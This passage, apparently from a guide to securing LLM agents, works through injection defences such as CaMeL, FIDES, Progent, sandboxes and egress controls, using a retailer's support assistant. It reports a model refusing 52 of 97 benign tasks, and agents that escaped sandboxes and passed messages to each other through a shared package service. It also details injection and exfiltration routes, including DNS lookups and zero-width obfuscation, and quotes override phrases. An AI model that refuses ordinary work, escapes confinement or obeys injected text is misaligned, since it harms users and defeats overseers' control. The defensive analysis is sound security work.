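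Strict limits on the quarantined model's answers reduce this freedom but do not always remove it. For an agent that writes software, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest limiting names taken from untrusted documentation to 30 characters. Willison wonders whether an attacker could still do harm with a name like `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance()`, which hints at a command for deleting files.

Code-then-execute extends the dual LLM pattern. The privileged model writes a program in advance, including its calls to tools and to quarantined models, and other software runs it. Programs can contain loops and conditions, so this design can handle more varied jobs than a list of calls. Like a fixed plan, it can still pass on an attacker's text. A program that emails John Doe his schedule will also email him whatever an attacker wrote in the calendar.

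The context-minimization pattern deals with hostile text in the user's own request. The application turns the request into something narrower, such as a database query, and removes the original wording before a model writes the answer. If a customer asks for a quote on a car and adds an instruction to give a large discount, the model that writes the quote never receives that instruction, though the customer can still influence the query. Willison, who found this pattern slightly confusing, thinks it works if the results can't include the original text. The results also need to be free of other hostile text, such as a gift message the same attacker wrote last month.

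### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) is a code-then-execute system that Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025. It treats the person making the request as trusted, so it suits a tool for the retailer's staff better than one that the public can use. For example, an employee might ask it to reply to the newest email with the delivery date of the order mentioned there.

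The planning model receives the employee's request and descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, along these lines:

```
email  = read_newest_email()
number = ask_quarantined_model("Which order?", email.body)
order  = look_up_order(number)
send_email(email.sender, order.delivery_date)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program and makes the tool calls. At the second line, it passes the email to the quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value. The interpreter never passes that value to the planning model. An injection in the email can change the order number but can't add a fifth line to the program.

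The interpreter also attaches labels to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that these labels record where a value came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls them "capabilities", although they differ from Hardy's capabilities, which carried permission to use a file. The order number inherits the email's label because it came from the email. The delivery date's label lets only staff and the customer who placed the order read the date.

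Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. Suppose text in the email causes the quarantined model to return 48214, a neighbour's order. The program runs as written, but at the last line the policy blocks the message because the email's sender isn't among the people who may read this delivery date. Without that policy, the attacker would receive the neighbour's data even though nobody had tampered with the program.

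CaMeL can enforce only the policies that somebody has written, and each policy checks one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that such policies can't express a rule like requiring an agent to resolve or escalate a security ticket before it finishes. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before it runs. It converts the program into a map of every state the program could reach, then uses software called a model checker to search all the paths through the map for one that breaks the rule. If the checker finds one, the planning model receives a description of that path and tries to repair the program.

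CaMeLoT saves work by rejecting programs that break a rule before any tool runs. If a program disconnects a computer from the network without the required approval, CaMeL would detect this only at the moment of disconnection, perhaps after a long analysis. Because CaMeLoT simplifies loops to keep the map finite, it may also reject some safe programs. The retailer could use the same method for a rule such as "no refund before a check of the delivery record".

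### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers have tested CaMeL and several related designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, a bank, a Slack account and a travel service. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals, and pairs each task with every attack goal from the same setting, for a total of 949 combinations. The attack arrives in the result of a tool call. In one task, the user asks the agent to read two people's websites and send them feedback. One site contains an attacker's message, signed "Emma Johnson", with a request to send Alice a link first. The benchmark records whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker achieved their goal.

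In 2025, CaMeL resisted AgentDojo's attacks much better than simpler defences such as marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request after it, with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks. It was also expensive to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median task as an agent without defences.

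*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) showed that CaMeL's protection can fail when one protected agent calls another. A user asked an orchestrating agent to send Julie a summary of some job applicants on Slack. The orchestrator used a database agent to fetch the data and a notification agent to send the message, and all three ran CaMeL. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents handled that instruction as data, but the orchestrator then put the summary into its request to the notification agent, whose planning model treats requests as trusted. That model wrote a program that messaged Julie and also emailed the outside address.

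Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request that one agent sends another into an instruction and a set of variables. The receiving agent's planning model gets only the instruction, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo that divides each setting's tools among two to four agents. The table gives attack success rates.

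| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The researchers switched off CaMeL's data policies for this test, so the figures show only the effect of protecting the plan. Flash Lite's low rate without CaMeL probably reflects limited ability more than resistance to attacks, since the model completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks. Fable 5's rate is hard to interpret because the model refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks even when no attack was present.

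Putting CaMeL in each agent also lowered task success on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for those two models. Most of the failures happened because the planning model had to finish its program before seeing any data. When a result shows that another tool call is necessary, an ordinary agent makes the call, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already provides for it.

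On these numbers alone, a builder using GPT-5.5 would complete fewer tasks with CaMeL and gain nothing, because the attacks already fail. The case for CaMeL depends on attacks that AgentDojo doesn't contain. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the 0% as general robustness, citing a large competition in which adaptive attackers had some success against every leading model. CaMeL limits the plan regardless of how an attacker words the attack.

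However, this limit depends on the interpreter working correctly. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies a flaw in the interpreter, which Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a program sets `damaged` to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if the quarantined model reports damage. If the model reports none, the line that makes the change never runs, and `damaged` can keep its trusted label even though its value depended on an untrusted email. Multi-CaMeL uses an extended version of the same interpreter and inherits the flaw.

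Hostile text can also affect which of a program's existing branches runs. If the program refunds damaged goods, an email that falsely reports damage leads to a refund. Separating the models will not prevent this, because the customer is lying, which was possible before the retailer had an assistant.

Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) designed *AgentSys* to avoid the rigidity of a program written in advance. The main agent hands each tool call to a worker with its own prompt. The worker reads the raw result and returns only values that fit a set format, and the main agent decides what to do next. This keeps raw results out of the main prompt, where injected text would otherwise remain for every later decision. In unprotected agents on four-call tasks, injections that arrived in the first round succeeded 60.53% of the time, compared with 15.38% for those that arrived in the second.

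On AgentDojo, AgentSys had an attack success rate of 2.19% with isolation alone and 0.78% with further checks on the workers. With those checks, it completed 64.36% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the 63.54% completed by an undefended agent. AgentSys is much more flexible than CaMeL, but its guarantee is weaker because the values that workers return still influence which tools the main agent calls.

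### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, which labels data by source and sensitivity and enforces limits on where it may go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft applied the idea to an ordinary agent loop in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). One label records integrity, meaning whether an outsider could have tampered with the data. Another records confidentiality, for example as a list of people who may read the data.

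When software combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label. Trusted text combined with untrusted text is untrusted. If staff and the customer may read one document and only staff may read the other, only staff may read a summary of both. The usual symbol for this operation is ⊔, so a model's output has the label

L(output) = L(input 1) ⊔ L(input 2) ⊔ … ⊔ L(input n)

The formula has to cover every input because any text in a prompt may have influenced any word of the output, and nobody can reliably tell which text did. A single email from a stranger therefore makes everything the model later produces in that conversation untrusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* gives the example of an email tool whose policy requires a trusted subject and body. An ordinary agent that has read untrusted mail can't use the tool, because its calls would always fail the policy check. CaMeL can, because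 it takes only the recipient's address from the untrusted email.

Costa and colleagues built an agent called FIDES. When a tool returns data that would make the label of the main prompt stricter, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to other tools without reading it. If it needs information about the contents, it can query a quarantined model, whose answer must fit a fixed format. For the kettle email, the question might be whether the customer reports damage, with "yes" and "no" as the only possible answers. A policy can then accept the answer into the main prompt, because neither word can carry an instruction. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES chooses its next step after each result, so it doesn't have to plan the whole job in advance.

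With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. Without policy checks, attacks succeeded against every design compared, including FIDES, so hiding text in variables isn't enough by itself. When the policies applied to both, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent using GPT-4o, and 16% more using OpenAI's o1. Without policies, its extra mechanisms reduced completed tasks by 6.3%. Those models are old now, and the size of the gains may have changed.

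Some requests are hard for any design of this kind. If a user asks an agent to complete today's tasks from a to-do list, the agent has to act on what the list says. Someone must then decide whether the people who can write to the list can be trusted to direct the agent.

### The support assistant, redesigned

CaMeL and FIDES both assume that the person making the request is trustworthy, but at a support address that person is the stranger who wrote the email. The retailer's developers should therefore write the plan in advance as ordinary code instead of letting a model plan from the email. A quarantined model only reads the email and fills in a short form.

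| Step | Who or what does it | What a hostile email can still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Read the email | A quarantined model fills in a request type, an order number and a fault, using set options and formats | A false entry on the form |
| Fetch the order | Software searches only the verified sender's account and leaves out gift messages and notes | The wrong choice among the sender's own orders |
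| Decide on the refund | Software applies written limits and passes unusual cases to staff | A refund for a fault that doesn't exist |
| Reply | Software fills in a standard letter and sends it to the verified sender | The wrong standard letter |

The attacker who claims by email that a supervisor has approved refunds on a whole year of orders now achieves very little. The quarantined model may well accept the claim, but the form has no field for a supervisor's approval, and the software handles one order per email. At most, the attacker can get a refund on something he bought himself, up to the retailer's limit. Even then, he has to report damage falsely, which he could have done in an ordinary email.

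General questions need a different arrangement, because a standard letter can't explain how to descale a particular kettle. A separate model can answer them from the help articles if it has no access to orders or refunds and its reply goes only to the person who asked. An attacker could still get the model to write something offensive, then post a screenshot of it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the same risk for a furniture shop's chatbot. So these replies need a guardrail.

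The retailer gives up a lot of flexibility with this design. The first version could have handled a single email asking for a refund on the kettle, a new delivery address for the toaster and advice on which model is quieter. The redesigned assistant picks one request type or passes the email to staff. If a customer asks for a half refund because their sister wants the cracked kettle for parts, the assistant can't agree to it. It also can't notice something odd in an order and decide to investigate. Its letters will also sound standardized.

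If 10% of the retailer's 100,000 daily emails don't fit the form, staff have 10,000 to answer. At two minutes each, that is about 333 hours of work a day, or about 45 full-time jobs. Before launch, the retailer should run the form on a few thousand past emails to measure the actual share that don't fit. It can then add request types one at a time, starting with the most common, and work out the worst case for each before enabling it. The retailer's own staff can use a more flexible assistant built on CaMeL or FIDES, because the person making the request is an employee.

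## Enforcing permissions outside the model

The redesigned assistant limits losses only if its refund rules apply to every refund. If the payment system also accepts requests by a route that skips the rules, an attacker only has to find that route. Operating systems address the same problem with files by requiring programs to request access through trusted code, which checks every request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes the same arrangement for agents, with the model treated as the untrusted program.

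### The parts that have to be right

The reference monitor sits between the model and everything the model can affect. When the model requests a refund of £34.99 on order 48213, the monitor checks the request against the written policy, then either passes it to the payment system or refuses it. Complete mediation means that every action must go through the reference monitor. The monitor can consist of several programs, such as a gateway in front of the tools and a proxy for network traffic, provided that together they check every action before it happens.

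A system's trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of parts whose correctness its security depends on. The support assistant's TCB includes the monitor, its policy, the operating system and any sandbox. It also includes the sign-in service that establishes who the customer is, and the database fields that record who bought what and for how much. An error in any of these could let a false refund through. The model, its prompt and its guardrails are outside the TCB, so even if they all fail at once, the worst result is something the policy allows.

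This holds only if the model can't tamper with the TCB. The paper therefore treats the model as a possible attacker of the monitor, so the monitor has to handle any request, however unusual. The assistant must also be unable to edit its own policy.

A small TCB has fewer places for bugs, and the paper recommends minimal, purpose-built components. But purpose-built components carry their own risk. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that widely used sandboxing tools held up, while a network proxy the company had written itself failed. The retailer can follow both pieces of advice by using established software for sign-in, permissions and sandboxing, and writing only the refund rules, which nobody else can supply.

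A monitor that enforces its policy perfectly is little help if the policy allows too much. The principle of least privilege is to give each component only the permissions its task needs.

### Eleven attacks on real products

The paper examines eleven attacks on commercial agents and lists the security principles that each product violated. Its summary table marks at least two violations for every attack, and three for two of them. These are the counts for each principle:

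| Principle | Attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow: data goes only where the policy permits | 11 | A hidden prompt in a message made Microsoft Copilot collect private data and put it in a link |
| Least privilege | 6 | Devin, a coding agent, could make any service on its machine public, including one that exposed all its files |
| Complete mediation | 3 | Encoded text got past DeepSeek's input filter and ran as code in the user's browser |
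| Tamper resistance: attackers can't alter the TCB | 2 | Amp, another coding agent, could edit the settings that listed which commands it could run without asking |
| Allowing for human error | 2 | A web page used a trick designed for people to make an agent run a malicious command |

The exact counts depend on judgement, since the paper's descriptions of two attacks mention principles that its table leaves out. The 11 out of 11 result is also less striking because the paper defines information flow broadly enough to include accepting instructions from an unknown source, which is close to a definition of prompt injection.

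The sample is also narrow. Ten of the eleven attacks come from the blog of one security researcher, J. Rehberger, and that blog is among the paper's listed affiliations. The paper didn't rebuild the products and repeat the attacks. For several of the attacks, the desired defence is still an open research problem, according to the paper. The analysis is still useful to a reviewer because most of the flaws, such as an agent being able to edit its own list of permitted commands, would be visible in a design document without testing a model.

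### Identity and credentials

The first control is a separate identity for each agent. The assistant that handles refunds and the model that answers questions about descaling should have different accounts, so each can have its own permissions. Staff can then see in the logs which one did what, and switch off one without the other.

It is less clear whether an agent should have its own permissions or borrow those of the person it serves. Anthropic considers the question open and suspects the answer will be a blend. A blend suits the retailer. The refund assistant has its own identity, which limits it to three tools. For each email, the verified customer's limits also apply, so the assistant can do only what both sets of limits allow.

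The second control is to replace a permanent password with a credential that expires soon and covers only the current ticket. With a permanent password to the order database, a misled assistant could read every order. If it holds a token for one customer instead, the database blocks access to any other customer's order, even if a bug in the monitor lets the request through. Anthropic does something similar in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. The virtual machine that runs the agent's code never receives the user's credentials. It gets a token for that session, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's access.

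The retailer has to choose how long a token lasts. Five minutes is plenty for an email that takes seconds to process. If a refund waits overnight for a member of staff, its token will expire, and the system should then check the policy again and issue a new token. Extending the old token would recreate the weakness in the six agencies' scenario, where an agent relied on permissions that the system had checked only at start-up.

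The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) describes a gym reservation agent whose permissions limited which service it could call, but not whose reservations it could act on. CoSAI recommends tying each permission to a principal (the person or agent acting), an action, a resource and a condition. In the kettle example, these would be this customer, a refund, order 48213, and an amount no higher than the price paid. If one agent passes work to another, the permission should get narrower at each step.

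### A policy for the support assistant

The third control is a policy check on every tool call. A policy for the redesigned assistant can fit on one page:

```
Refuse any call that no rule below allows.

look_up_order(order)
  refuse if order.customer is not ticket.customer
  otherwise allow

refund(order, amount)
  refuse if order.customer is not ticket.customer
  refuse if amount <= 0
  refuse if amount > order.paid - order.refunded
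  ask staff if amount > £50
  ask staff if ticket.customer had 2 refunds in the last 30 days
  ask staff if refunds_this_hour + amount > £10,000
  otherwise allow, to the original card

send_letter(letter, order)
  refuse if letter is not on the approved list
  refuse if order.customer is not ticket.customer
  otherwise allow, to the customer's address on file
```

Only the order number, the amount and the choice of letter can come from a model or an email, and the retailer has to check their format. The monitor gets every other fact from the retailer's own systems. `ticket.customer` has to come from the sign-in service, because a model that could set it could open any customer's orders.

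The refund for the kettle passes every test. A second refund of £34.99 on the same order fails because the customer has already received a full refund.

This policy is short, but it could still contain serious mistakes. For example, orders from guest shoppers might have a blank customer field. If someone emails without signing in, `ticket.customer` may be blank too, and a careless comparison would treat the two blanks as a match and give that person access to every guest order. Two requests for the same refund could also arrive at the same instant, and both could pass before either payment appears in the records. To prevent this, the monitor has to reserve the money as part of the check.

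The last two "ask staff" rules for refunds are rate and spending caps, the fourth control. They limit losses even when the retailer has failed to predict the attack. Suppose the assistant refunds about £7,000 in its busiest normal hour. The cap would limit automatic refunds to £10,000 an hour, so if staff took three hours to notice an attack, the loss would be no more than £30,000. Without a cap, the loss could include every refundable order in the database.

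Attackers can also exploit the hourly cap by flooding the shop with false claims, which uses up the hour's allowance and makes honest customers wait. The limit for each customer makes this harder, and sending excess claims to staff is kinder to honest customers than refusing them.

### Policies written by a model

Hand-written rules suit an assistant that does only a few tasks. They are less practical for a general assistant, which might summarise a report for one employee and book a train for the next. A single policy covering both tasks would give each one permissions it doesn't need.

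*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has an LLM write a policy for each task. The policy lists the tool calls the agent may make and the argument values it may use, and ordinary software blocks everything else. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list turns out to require posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the LLM proposes adding tools for reading email and posting to Slack. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The policy has no rule that allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call.

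The LLM that updates the policy could itself fall for the injection and propose a rule for sending email. Progent therefore compares every new policy with the old one, using a program that can determine logically whether one set of rules permits more than another. It applies a narrower policy automatically, but a wider one needs approval. If P₁ is the set of calls that the first policy allows, P₂ the set after the first update, and so on, then without approval

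P₁ ⊇ P₂ ⊇ P₃ ⊇ …

meaning that each set contains the next. On AgentDojo, only 6% of updates needed approval. Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second benchmark it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

The guarantee covers changes to the policy, but it doesn't show that P₁ was right or that an approved expansion was wise. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) count any action outside the minimal set that a request needs as a violation of least privilege, but they concede that this set is often unknown in advance. When it is unknown, nobody can prove that P₁ matches it.

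*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the same difficulty as one of translation. A generated policy is correct only if it gives the same answer as the original instruction in every situation the agent could meet. But an instruction such as "don't share sensitive data" doesn't define "sensitive", so any automatic check of the policy against the instruction has to interpret the instruction, and can get it wrong. Existing systems usually leave the translation to an LLM and don't validate the result, so the monitor enforces any mistakes in the policy along with the rest of it.

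Hand-written policies aren't guaranteed to be correct either. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) calls writing them error-prone and says that Progent's guarantees depend on them being correct and complete. It also warns that Progent's policy updates may loosen the limits when a tool's result is hostile. Requiring approval is meant to prevent that, but Progent can also be set to approve every expansion automatically, which would remove the protection. Still, the retailer can review a hand-written policy once, test it on a thousand old tickets and then use the same text for every email, whereas a generated policy is new each time and usually nobody reads it.

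Ji and colleagues offer a compromise called SEAgent, in which developers label each agent, tool and database once, then write rules about which labelled parts may influence which others. This is a form of information-flow control. No attack succeeded on their benchmarks, and the agent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected one. They assume the tools themselves are trustworthy.

Like CaMeL and FIDES, Progent is designed for requests from trusted users, so it doesn't suit the public support address. An attacker could ask for a refund on someone else's order, and a model might write a policy that allows it. The retailer should write the support assistant's policy by hand and use generated policies only for tools restricted to its staff.

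### Sandboxes and what they leave out

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses the software inside it can reach. It matters most for agents that run code. The redesigned assistant doesn't run code, and the retailer gains more from withholding that ability than from granting it and confining it. But customers send photos and PDFs, and a malicious file can exploit flaws in the software that opens them. That software should run in a sandbox with no credentials or network access, and the system should delete the sandbox after each file.

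Isolation options range from restrictions on a single program, through containers that share the host's operating system, to a virtual machine with its own operating system. Stronger isolation usually takes longer to start and makes activity inside harder to monitor. When Anthropic put Cowork in a virtual machine, its customers' security software could no longer monitor activity inside it.

A reviewer should also ask which parts of the agent are inside the sandbox. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has a sandbox for the commands it runs, but Anthropic states that the program's built-in file tools and connections to outside tools still run directly on the user's computer. The phrase "the agent is sandboxed" in a design document could describe this arrangement or one that confines the whole program.

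### Outgoing traffic

The sixth control is an allow list of the network addresses the assistant may contact, which limits where stolen data can be sent. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded an employee to paste a prompt disguised as routine instructions into Claude Code. The prompt told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Defences in the model rely on what the user wants, and the user had entered this instruction, so only limits on files and outgoing traffic would have stopped the attack.

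An allow list can have gaps. In 2025, Rehberger reported that Claude Code could leak data through domain-name lookups, which computers use to turn a web address into a numerical one. Instructions hidden in a code file led Claude Code to read secret keys on the developer's computer. It asked for permission before running many commands that might send data to unknown addresses, but its list of safe commands included a network command that performed a lookup, and the lookup itself could send the keys out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the leak to failures of least privilege and secure information flow, because the agent had access to more commands than its task needed and nothing stopped secret data from reaching an outside server. A builder who lists permitted web addresses therefore has to restrict name lookups as well.

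Attackers can steal data even through a permitted address. Cowork's allow list included Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher put hidden instructions in a file, along with a key to an attacker's Anthropic account, and Claude uploaded the user's files to that account. The proxy let the upload through because its destination was approved. Anthropic now rejects requests that don't carry the session's own token, and regards an allow list as a "capability grant", because permitting an address permits everything the agent can do there.

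The retailer could repeat this mistake with its email provider. If the list permits the provider's address, an assistant with the wrong key could send mail from anyone's account there. The proxy should check the account as well as the destination.

### Human approval

The last control is to have a person approve actions that the retailer can't undo. This control also loses effectiveness faster than the others. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and that the more prompts people saw, the less attention they paid to each, an effect called approval fatigue.

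Most of what a coding tool asks to do is harmless, so a careful person might also approve 93% of requests. A better test of carelessness would be how often people approve actions they should refuse, which Anthropic doesn't report. It does report that experienced users let Claude act without asking about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt it more. They have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble, which works only if they notice the trouble in time.

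One remedy is to ask users for permission less often. In Anthropic's internal use, permission prompts fell by 84% when Claude Code's commands ran in a sandbox, where they could change files only in the project folder and had no network access by default. This figure measures interruptions, not attacks prevented, but it shows that hard limits can replace many decisions that people were making in a hurry.

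Another remedy is to have a model approve the safer actions. Anthropic's version blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of the actions in which Claude goes beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic presents it as one layer to use inside a sandbox, not instead of one.

The retailer can control how many refunds need staff approval. If the assistant handles 2,000 refunds a day and the policy sends 2% to staff, they have 40 to review, few enough to read properly. At 30%, they would have 600 and would soon be approving them without reading them properly.

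The approval screen should show the order, the price, earlier refunds and the destination card, all taken from the retailer's records, because an attacker may influence a summary written by the model. After approval, the system must carry out exactly the action shown, and ask again if anything about it changes. Staff must also be able to judge the request. Claude Code could rely on approvals at first because most of its users are developers who understand commands. For Cowork's less technical users, Anthropic chose a fixed boundary instead.

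### The shared package service

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, during security tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work in separate sandboxes, without internet access or any way to contact each other. But they could install software through a shared package service that had its own internet connection. The agents found that they could leave messages for each other in the service and make it send requests for them. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

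*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies three failures. Mediation was not complete, because the package service made outside requests that no monitor had authorised. Information flow was insecure, because separate runs could write to and read from the same place. The agents had more access than least privilege allows, because access meant for fetching packages let them reach the whole internet. The package service was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

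OpenAI had seen some of the activity in late May. In early July it rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, but the agents soon found new ways to communicate and get online. OpenAI has since added controls meant to ensure that one compromised program or supporting service isn't enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.

A retailer's assistant is unlikely to attack anyone's servers by itself, but its sessions may well share services, such as a log or a store of remembered facts about customers. An attacker's email could then leave an instruction there that the assistant reads while handling someone else's ticket. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison, says email, Slack and shared documents could likewise carry hostile instructions from one agent to the next. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*,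 add that undoing the damage is much harder once agents share memory.

To find such routes, a reviewer can list every service the assistant can reach, then check what each of those services can reach and whether one session can read what another has written. The second check is easy to forget because the answer isn't in the assistant's own configuration.

### Whether any sandbox can hold a capable model

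Some people doubt that better engineering will be enough, because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to find a flaw in whatever confines it. Recent events give them good reason. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) notes that Anthropic has found similar incidents of its own. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that another agent escaped on 20 September, a month after OpenAI announced stronger sandboxes. The agent was supposed to have no internet access but reached a public chatbot through the domain name system (DNS). OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models while it fixed the gap.

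Virtual machines, which many builders regard as the strong option, can also fail to contain a model. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) cites a test by the security company Trail of Bits in which a model specialised in hacking escaped repeatedly. The tester concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too many features that such a model can attack.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* blames the Hugging Face incident on gaps in OpenAI's restrictions and argues that explicit policies have three advantages over relying on a model's good behaviour. People can trace each decision to a rule. They can check the rules and the enforcement software against a specification, as well as test them on known attacks. They can also tighten a policy without losing protection, because a policy that permits fewer actions still forbids everything it forbade before.

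The paper states that the third advantage depends on enforcement that is correct and doesn't change, which is what the sceptics doubt. A stricter policy doesn't help against an agent that has taken control of the monitor. The reply therefore doesn't settle the dispute over whether people can build enforcement software with no flaw that a capable model could find and use. For large, general-purpose services such as a package manager, the record so far supports the sceptics, and the paper itself says that confinement is particularly difficult when it depends on such services.

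The support assistant is much easier to secure than an agent that runs code, which can try millions of different things against its sandbox. The assistant's model fills in a form with a request type, an order number and a fault, and even an expert hacker would struggle to take over a payment system through those three fields. The retailer keeps this advantage only if it doesn't add tools. If it later lets the assistant run code or browse the web, it should assume the sandbox will fail at some point, and keep the refund credentials and customer records on systems the sandbox can't reach.

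## Validating what enters the model and what leaves it

The support assistant's three fields protect the payment system only if ordinary software checks their contents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts such checks among the core principles of computer security and recommends checking inputs against explicit criteria and rejecting any that fail.

Validation can prove that data has a permitted form, but not that well-formed prose is harmless. A program can confirm that an order number has exactly five digits, or that a message is under a length limit and contains no invisible characters. The sentence "A supervisor has already approved this refund" passes both message checks, and so does "The kettle arrived cracked", whether or not it's true. Validation is therefore most useful when it reduces the amount of prose that reaches anything important.

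### Why lists of hostile phrases fail

David C advises against relying on a deny list, which blocks known bad phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword the same attack in endless ways. The attacker could write "disregard the above", switch to Welsh, or claim that a supervisor has approved the refund. An allow list avoids this problem by accepting only input in a specified form. For example, a rule that accepts only five digits rejects any attack that doesn't fit into five digits.

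*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) tested a purely pattern-based input filter and concluded that such filters have a "structural ceiling" on subtle indirect injections. A deny list can still catch attacks copied from the internet, but the retailer should use it to flag emails, not block them.

Rejecting bad input is safer than repairing it. If a filter deletes the word "ignore" and passes on the rest, an attacker can write "igignorenore", which the deletion turns into "ignore". Repairing simple values is risky too. A routine that removes everything except digits turns "4821 (3 items)" into 48213, which may be another customer's order. The retailer can avoid this by rejecting the value and asking the customer to check it, which takes the customer a minute.

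Rejection is harder when the malicious text arrives in a tool result halfway through a job. *SPILLWAY* (2026) describes a system that blocks harmful actions and, separately, cleans tool results with fixed rules so that an injection doesn't distract the agent from the user's task. The rules remove forged role headers, text that addresses the agent about its task, and claims that a payee's account has changed. One rule targets the exact template that a benchmark uses for its injections, so it will improve the benchmark score but won't stop an attacker who uses different formatting.

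### From the mail server to the guardrail

Later checks on an email rely on earlier ones, so the retailer should authenticate the source first. Mail servers can check whether a message came from the domain in the sender's address, but this doesn't prove that the customer wrote it, since someone else may have her password. Before the assistant opens an order, the retailer can ask her to sign in through its website.

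The next controls are limits on size and rate. A rate limit makes it harder to refine an attack by trial and error. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) used automated attacks on an undefended version of Google's Gemini 2.0. Their most efficient method succeeded almost every time in nearly all settings, usually after no more than a few thousand queries. If a rate limit allowed an attacker ten emails a day, 2,000 attempts would take 200 days. However, an attacker can use many addresses or practise on a private copy of the model.

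The software should then normalise the text, which means converting different encodings of the same characters to a standard form. For example, a common method called NFKC converts Unicode's full-width letters to ordinary ones. A separate step should remove Unicode's zero-width characters, which are invisible. If an attacker puts one between each letter of "ignore", the word looks normal on a screen, but a program searching for it won't find it. In HTML emails, the software should also discard hidden text, such as white text on a white background.

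All this normalisation has to happen before the guardrail checks the email. Otherwise the guardrail may miss a disguised instruction, and normalisation will then remove the disguise before the model receives it. Meta changed how Prompt Guard 2 divides text into tokens so that inserted spaces and broken-up words are less likely to get an attack past it, but it probably won't catch every trick.

*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) measured the effect of cleaning on 6,200 web pages written in the style of social media. Some of the pages contained hidden instructions. An LLM answered questions using the pages, and the table shows how often it followed those instructions.

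| Where the instruction was | No cleaning | HTML cleaned | Characters normalised | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text positioned off the screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Text with zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |

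Each kind of cleaning helped only against the tricks it was designed for, so the retailer needs both. The last column also includes a rule that every sentence of the answer must cite a passage, which accounts for part of the improvement. Cleaning the HTML added 3.1% to the response time, and normalisation added less than 0.5%. In a separate test on 2,350 real web pages, adaptive attacks raised the success rate against all the defences from 4.3% to 5.4%. About half of the remaining failures involved visible instructions, which this kind of cleaning does not remove.

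Normalisation can also damage legitimate text. NFKC changes "½" to "1⁄2", so a "1½ litre kettle" becomes an "11⁄2 litre kettle". Removing zero-width characters can break Persian spelling and some emoji. The retailer should therefore keep the original email for staff and give the cleaned copy only to the guardrail and the model.

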